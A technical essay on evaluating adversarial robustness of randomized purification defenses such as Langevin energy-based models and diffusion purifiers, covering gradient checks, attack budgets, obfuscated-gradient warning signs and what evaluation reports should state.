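| Purifier | BPDA | Full or surrogate gradient | Gap in points | Second accuracy as a share of the first |
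|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth EBM | 49.80% | 6.08% | 43.7 | 12% |
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% | 44.3 | 49% |
| Discrete-time diffusion | 76.47% | 35.48% | 41.0 | 46% |
| The same, trained on CINIC-10 | 43.33% | 37.89% | 5.4 | 87% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% | 33.4 | 50% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% | 51.5 | 32% |

Switching the attack from BPDA to full gradients lowered accuracy by the same number of percentage points for DiffPure and the smooth EBM, but DiffPure retained about half of its BPDA accuracy and the smooth EBM an eighth.

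The gap also varies between models, so a reader cannot correct an old BPDA result by subtracting a constant. For the fourth row, Du and colleagues trained the diffusion model on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet images. Its full-gradient accuracy was close to that of the model trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but its accuracy under BPDA was 33 points lower, a difference they do not explain.

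Differentiating through a Langevin step on an energy network requires the network's second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere with LeakyReLU. A score or diffusion network outputs the step direction itself, so an attacker needs only its first derivative. For example, the Jacobian of an ADP step with a fixed step size is I + α ∂s/∂x, which would be informative even with LeakyReLU. The diffusion chains are also shorter, at 100 steps instead of 1,500.

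The Langevin chain starts from the attacked image and applies one energy function throughout, adding the same small amount of noise at every step. DiffPure first adds a large amount of noise to the image, then removes it using a score suited to each noise level. Nie and colleagues credited this design with much of their defense's robustness. With the same network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64% for their sampler, 38.54% for Langevin sampling and 39.86% for deterministic denoising.

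That evidence now looks weak. Attacks with full gradients reduce DiffPure's accuracy to about 42%, so much of its advantage over the other two samplers probably came from the adjoint attack's difficulty with a noisy chain. The quality of the generative model may matter more than the sampler. The original EBM has fewer than 700,000 weights, while ADP's score network has 29.7 million. Du and colleagues also trained a diffusion purifier on FOOD, a dataset unlike CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under full gradients was 7.65%, almost as low as the smooth EBM's. Separating the sampler's effect from the model's would require running both samplers on the same network and attacking each with full gradients.

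## Checking whether an evaluation of a randomized purifier is strong enough

An attack on a randomized purifier can run without an error message, stop improving and still miss most of the adversarial examples, as BPDA did on the smooth EBM. An evaluator should check the gradient first, because a wrong gradient makes every later result hard to interpret, and the check takes minutes while a full attack takes days.

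### Checking the gradient

An evaluator can first check the attack's gradients on chains short enough for ordinary backpropagation, perhaps 10, 50 and 100 steps long. For one image and one fixed sequence of noise, the evaluator computes the gradient by ordinary backpropagation and again by the method the attack will use. The evaluator then records the relative difference between the two gradients and the share of pixel values on which their signs agree, since PGD uses only the signs.

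With checkpointing, the two gradients should differ only by rounding error, as Du and colleagues found. A larger difference often means that the backward pass replayed a step with different noise, or that a network was in training mode. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic separates rounding from programming errors. Rounding error shrinks by many orders of magnitude, while a programming error stays about the same size and has to be fixed before any attack runs. The adjoint method and shortened surrogates will produce somewhat different gradients by design. If the difference grows quickly between 10 and 100 steps, checkpointing is the better choice.

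Two programs that both leave out the energy's curvature will agree perfectly, so the next check is for second derivatives that vanish. Choose a random pattern u of +1s and −1s, and use automatic differentiation to compute the product ∇²U(x)u at several images along a chain. Compare it with the finite difference

[ ∇U(x + δu) − ∇U(x) ] / δ, with δ = 0.01

which is about the size of the noise in one Langevin step. If automatic differentiation gives exactly zero and the finite difference does not, the attack gradient omits curvature that affects the chain. One possible cause is code that treats the energy gradient as a constant, which the evaluator can repair. The other is a piecewise-linear activation such as LeakyReLU. In that case, use a smooth activation, either in the backward pass alone or in a retrained model. For a score or diffusion purifier, run the same test on the first derivative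 of the network's output.

A nonzero second derivative can still give a useless gradient, for example if the activation bends too sharply for the chains to sample the bend. The evaluator should therefore take one attack step of 2/255 and measure the average loss over new chains before and after it. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across chains, detecting a rise of 0.1 at three standard errors takes about 1,800 chains before the step and 1,800 after it. With 50 images, that is 36 chains per image before the step and 36 after. If the loss does not rise, a longer attack is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should try a wider bend or a different backward pass.

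### Raising the budget and the bound

Once the gradient passes, the evaluator can double the attack steps and the attack replicates separately until accuracy stops falling. Each run uses the same images, so the evaluator compares results image by image. If a doubled budget breaks 12 images that had survived but fails on 3 that the smaller budget had broken, the net change is 9 images, with a standard error of about √(12 + 3), or 4. On 200 images, this paired comparison can detect a drop of 4 or 5 points, which would be within the margins of error if the two accuracies were measured separately.

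If accuracy still falls when the attack budget increases, the reported figure is too high and the budget has to increase again. Croce and colleagues saw this with a purifier on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. A direct attack left robust accuracy at 29.1%, and using 1,000 iterations with ten restarts lowered it to 25.0%.

The next check is to raise ε from 8/255 to 16, 32, 64 and 128/255. At 128/255, or about 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey square. The averaged classifier gives that square a single label, which is right for about a tenth of a balanced CIFAR-10 test set. No defense can therefore have a true robust accuracy much above 10% at this bound, and a good attack should bring the measured accuracy close to zero.

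An evaluator who raises ε has to raise the step size too. Fifty steps of 2/255 can change a pixel value by at most 100/255, so an attack that keeps that step size may fail at ε = 128/255 for that reason alone. If accuracy stays high after the evaluator corrects the step size, they need to recheck the gradient. Zero accuracy is only weak evidence of a good attack, because even an attack with a poor gradient lowers accuracy a lot when it can change pixel values by half their range.

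### Trying weaker attacks and re-scoring

Attacks with less information should not beat the main attack. The evaluator can test this with transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial images made against the base classifier, a shorter chain or another purifier. The evaluator can also run gradient-free attacks such as Square, which uses the classifier's scores, and RayS, which uses only its labels. If either kind of attack breaks many images that survived the main attack, the main attack is stuck, and the evaluator should recheck how the gradient is computed or try another loss.

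Published evaluations have failed this check. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but 67% on images transferred from another model, as Athalye and colleagues point out. Another defense adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer. Its designers reported 79.2% robust accuracy, but when Croce and colleagues ran RayS with 10,000 queries, accuracy was 66.6%, the same as without the defense.

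Gradient-free attacks are slow against a long chain. With 50 chains per query, 10,000 queries take 750 million Langevin steps for one image, or about 18 hours on one graphics card at the speed Hill and colleagues report. Fixing the noise and using a single chain reduces this to about 22 minutes. The evaluator should then compare the result with the main attack on the same fixed-noise version, because fooling one fixed chain does not show that the attack also fools the averaged classifier.

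Athalye and colleagues recommend using the strongest attack on each image, then averaging over the images. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but succeed on different images, their combined accuracy is below 50%. With a random purifier, the evaluator should choose the candidate with the highest loss for each image and classify it using new Langevin chains.

The final check is to purify the saved images with new noise and score them. If accuracy rises well above the figure recorded during the attack, some of the recorded breaks were false, and the new figure is the one to report. Scoring the same images a second time tests whether there are enough defense replicates. If many results change, more are needed.

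### Nine defenses that compute at test time

In the nine case studies by Croce and colleagues, the original papers had overestimated robust accuracy by about 5 to 52 points. Five of the defenses were added to a classifier that was already robust. Four of these made it slightly less robust, and the fifth made no difference. The defenses took 2 to 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone.

The most effective attack differed from one defense to the next, so Croce and colleagues give recommendations instead of a fixed test:

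1. Transfer attacks that work on the undefended classifier, and include perturbations that raise the loss without causing an error.
2. Use several black-box attacks to confirm that the defense is more robust than the classifier alone.
3. Run strong white-box attacks on the whole defense where possible. APGD with several losses and restarts was reliable in most cases.
4. If gradients fail, combine APGD with BPDA and try several approximations in the backward pass.
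5. For a random defense, use EOT or fix the seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defense, and expect it to beat attacks that ignore the defense.

The first item's advice about unsuccessful perturbations can change the measured accuracy considerably. One defense had 60.9% accuracy on images transferred from AutoAttack, whose output includes unaltered images, but 52.2% on transferred APGD images with the highest loss.

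For a Langevin purifier with a LeakyReLU energy, the third recommendation isn't enough, because the full gradient along each chain equals the BPDA gradient. The fourth recommendation is more useful. Croce and colleagues attacked a purifier that ran five optimization steps by averaging the classifier's gradients at the intermediate and final images, which reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The same method would be practical on a long chain, since using 15 intermediate images would add about 30% to the running time of 1,500 steps, but it would still leave out the energy's curvature.

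### The warning signs in the 2021 evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense obfuscates its gradients. The table compares these signs with the tests of the original long-run defense.

| Warning sign | What Hill and colleagues reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative attacks | No one-step attack on the purifier | Not tested |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | 78.91% on images transferred from the base classifier, 54.90% under BPDA with EOT | Passed for this transfer attack; gradient-free attacks not tested |
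| Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success | Accuracy at several values of ε, without discussing an unbounded attack | Not established |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No random search | Not tested |
| A larger bound does not increase success | 84.12% with no perturbation, 54.90% at 8/255 | Passed over this range |

The 2021 evaluation therefore showed none of the five signs clearly, although it did not test for several of them. Hill and colleagues increased the steps and replicates until the attack levelled off, and reasonably concluded that their figure was accurate for BPDA with EOT. But every chain omitted the same curvature, so adding steps or chains could not reveal the error.

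The clearest warnings came from outside these tests. One was their argument from chaos, which amounts to a claim that the defense obfuscates its gradients. The other was the weakness of earlier attacks through the chains of IGEBM and JEM.

Athalye and colleagues caution that their five signs of obfuscated gradients may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had started to treat the signs as a sufficient test. They studied defenses that inject random noise into the network, and argue that the list is not conclusive because some obfuscated gradients do not match it. Any of the signs indicates a problem, but an evaluator still has to check the gradient when none appear.

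### An audit of an invented report

Suppose a report describes a purifier with 1,000 Langevin steps and a LeakyReLU energy. The reported robust accuracy is 60% on 200 CIFAR-10 images under BPDA with EOT and 10 attack replicates. The report omits the natural accuracy and the number of defense replicates.

After an attack using BPDA with 10 replicates, the defense labeled 120 of 200 images correctly, or 60%. Without the natural accuracy, a reader cannot tell how many of the 80 errors the attack caused. The 95% margin of error is about ±7 points, so the same attack on the whole test set would probably leave between 53% and 67% accuracy. This interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling images, and a stronger attack might lower the accuracy further. If the scoring was sound, the true robust accuracy is unlikely to be above 67%, but it could be anywhere below that, including zero.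 The evaluation therefore supports only the claim that this attack left 60% accuracy on these images.

Raising the number of replicates from 10 to 30 would triple the running time and might lower accuracy a little, but all 30 chains would still lack the curvature. Three other experiments would be more useful.

The first check is to re-score the attacked and natural images with 50 new chains per image. This takes 20 million Langevin steps, or about half an hour on one GPU if the energy network is as small as the one in the 2021 defense. If robust accuracy rose from 60% to 66%, 12 of the 80 recorded errors would have been due to chance.

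Next, the evaluator should smooth the activation in the backward pass and attack 50 of the 120 surviving images with checkpointed gradients, using 20 chains and 100 attack steps. At the pace of Du and colleagues, this would take about seven hours on similar hardware. Suppose the attack succeeds on 40 of the 50 images and still succeeds when they are re-scored. Then an estimated 80% of the surviving images are vulnerable, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%, and robust accuracy falls from 60% to about 12%. If the attack succeeds on none, the substitute activation may be the cause, so the evaluator should measure whether its gradient raises the loss and try other widths.

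The third experiment compares the attack using the new gradient with Square, which doesn't need gradients. The evaluator fixes the noise, chooses 20 images that still survive, and runs both attacks on the fixed-noise defense. With 5,000 queries per image, Square would take about two and a half hours on one GPU. If Square broke images that the gradient attack could not, the new gradient would still be inadequate. If it broke no such images, the result would mildly support the gradient attack, since 5,000 queries is a small search over 3,072 pixel values.

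### Cost as a defense

Hill and colleagues, citing Athalye and colleagues, state that robustness does not depend on the attacker's or defender's computing resources. In the same discussion, they say the cost of their defense "poses a computational obstacle to attackers". Both statements can be true, since the first is about whether adversarial examples exist within the bound and the second is about the effort of finding them.

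Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computation artificially. They argue that a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Such limits can also be unreliable. The designers of a defense that randomly rescales and pads images had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

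Croce and colleagues doubt that defenses hundreds of times slower than an ordinary classifier are practical, but suggest that the extra computation could become a strength if it imposed even more computation on the attacker.

The attacker's computational disadvantage against the long-run purifier is modest. The 2021 attack, with all five restarts, takes 25 times as many Langevin steps as one classification with 150 chains. In the 2026 attack, the forward chains alone take 40 times as many steps as one classification with 50 chains, and the backward passes add more computation. Lengthening the chain hardly changes these ratios because it slows the attack and the classification by about the same factor. By contrast, each extra bit in a cryptographic key doubles the attacker's search but barely slows the owner.

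The defender also has to purify every image, including the natural ones, while the attacker needs compute only for the images they want to alter. The defender runs as many forward steps to classify 40 natural images as the attacker needs to make one adversarial image.

Computing time matters more to an attacker who needs thousands of different images or has a short deadline. A defender who uses one chain per image also raises the ratio from 40 to 2,000, but makes more mistakes on natural images. A designer who wants credit for this protection should report how many hours the attack takes on named hardware, separately from robust accuracy.

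A defense that takes a lot of compute to run is also harder to evaluate. Researchers use fewer images, shorter attacks and approximate gradients, and the last two make the defense look more robust than it is.

### Evaluation practice in October 2026

A recent example is *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026), which protects networks that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. The defense first purifies each recording lightly. If this changes the detector's score by more than a threshold, a diffusion model purifies the recording again, much more strongly. Otherwise, the detector receives the original recording.

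The adaptive attack uses EOT and BPDA, with the identity as the backward approximation, because backpropagating through the diffusion process is computationally demanding. It takes 20 PGD steps with 8 samples each, on 120 synthetic recordings. The table gives the equal error rate under ℓ∞ attacks. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects real speech, and a lower rate is better for the defender.

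| Detector | New defense, attack on the detector alone | New defense, adaptive attack | DiffPure, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.25% | 25.00% | 26.67% |
| RawGAT-ST | 4.33% | 13.33% | 14.17% |

The first column of results uses 600 synthetic recordings, so the samples differ, but the increase under the adaptive attack is much too large to be due to chance. The advantage over DiffPure under that attack is small. With 120 recordings of each kind, it corresponds to two recordings for AASIST and one for RawGAT-ST.

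Kayhan and Yan conclude that the defense remains effective under adaptive attack, but acknowledge that more steps or samples might weaken it. Their attack had a small budget, running the purifier 160 times per recording, compared with 2,000 times per image in the attack by Du and colleagues. Against the undefended RawGAT-ST detector, Kayhan and Yan had used 100 PGD steps. They also did not keep raising the budget until the error rate stopped rising. The identity gradient is a more basic weakness, which a larger budget wouldn't correct.

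The attack also has no separate term for staying below the threshold that triggers strong purification. Even so, about two thirds of the attacked recordings stayed below it. An attacker who optimized for this directly might do better.

Their concern about computing time is understandable. On the graphics card they used, the light and strong purifications together take about 48 seconds for AASIST, so 160 runs could take more than two hours per recording. But they could have tested the gradient on a few recordings. Even if exact gradients took four times as long, attacking ten recordings would take less than four days on one card. Li and colleagues had already attacked DiffPure with full gradients in 2024, so a method was available.

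### What a report should state

Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims, and recommend releasing the source code and trained model. For a randomized purifier, a reader needs enough detail to repeat both the attack and the scoring:

- **Threat model:** the norm and ε, whether the attacker knows the weights and the noise, and how many attempts the attacker has.
- **Defense:** the networks and their activations, the number and size of the sampling steps, and the number of chains behind each label.
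- **Gradient:** whether it is exact or approximate, the largest error in the short-chain comparison, and the result of the second-derivative test.
- **Attack:** the loss, number of steps, step size, replicates and restarts, with accuracy at half and double the chosen budget.
- **Scoring:** which attacked image the evaluator saved, and how many new chains decided its label.
- **Results:** natural and robust accuracy under the same decision rule, the number of images and how the evaluator chose them, and the margin of error.
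- **Other attacks:** the accuracy under each one, and under the best attack for each image.
- **Computation:** the hardware and the running time per image.

Releasing the attacked images lets other researchers re-score them without repeating days of computation. If the designers change the defense after the evaluation, they need to attack the new version too, since the old images were made for the earlier one.

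For the smooth EBM, the main claim could read: "With 1,500 Langevin steps before classification by a WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under attack was 6.08% on 510 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images (95% interval about 4% to 8.5%). The attack used an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, 100 PGD steps of 2/255 and exact gradients through 20 chains per step. We labeled each final image with 50 new chains."
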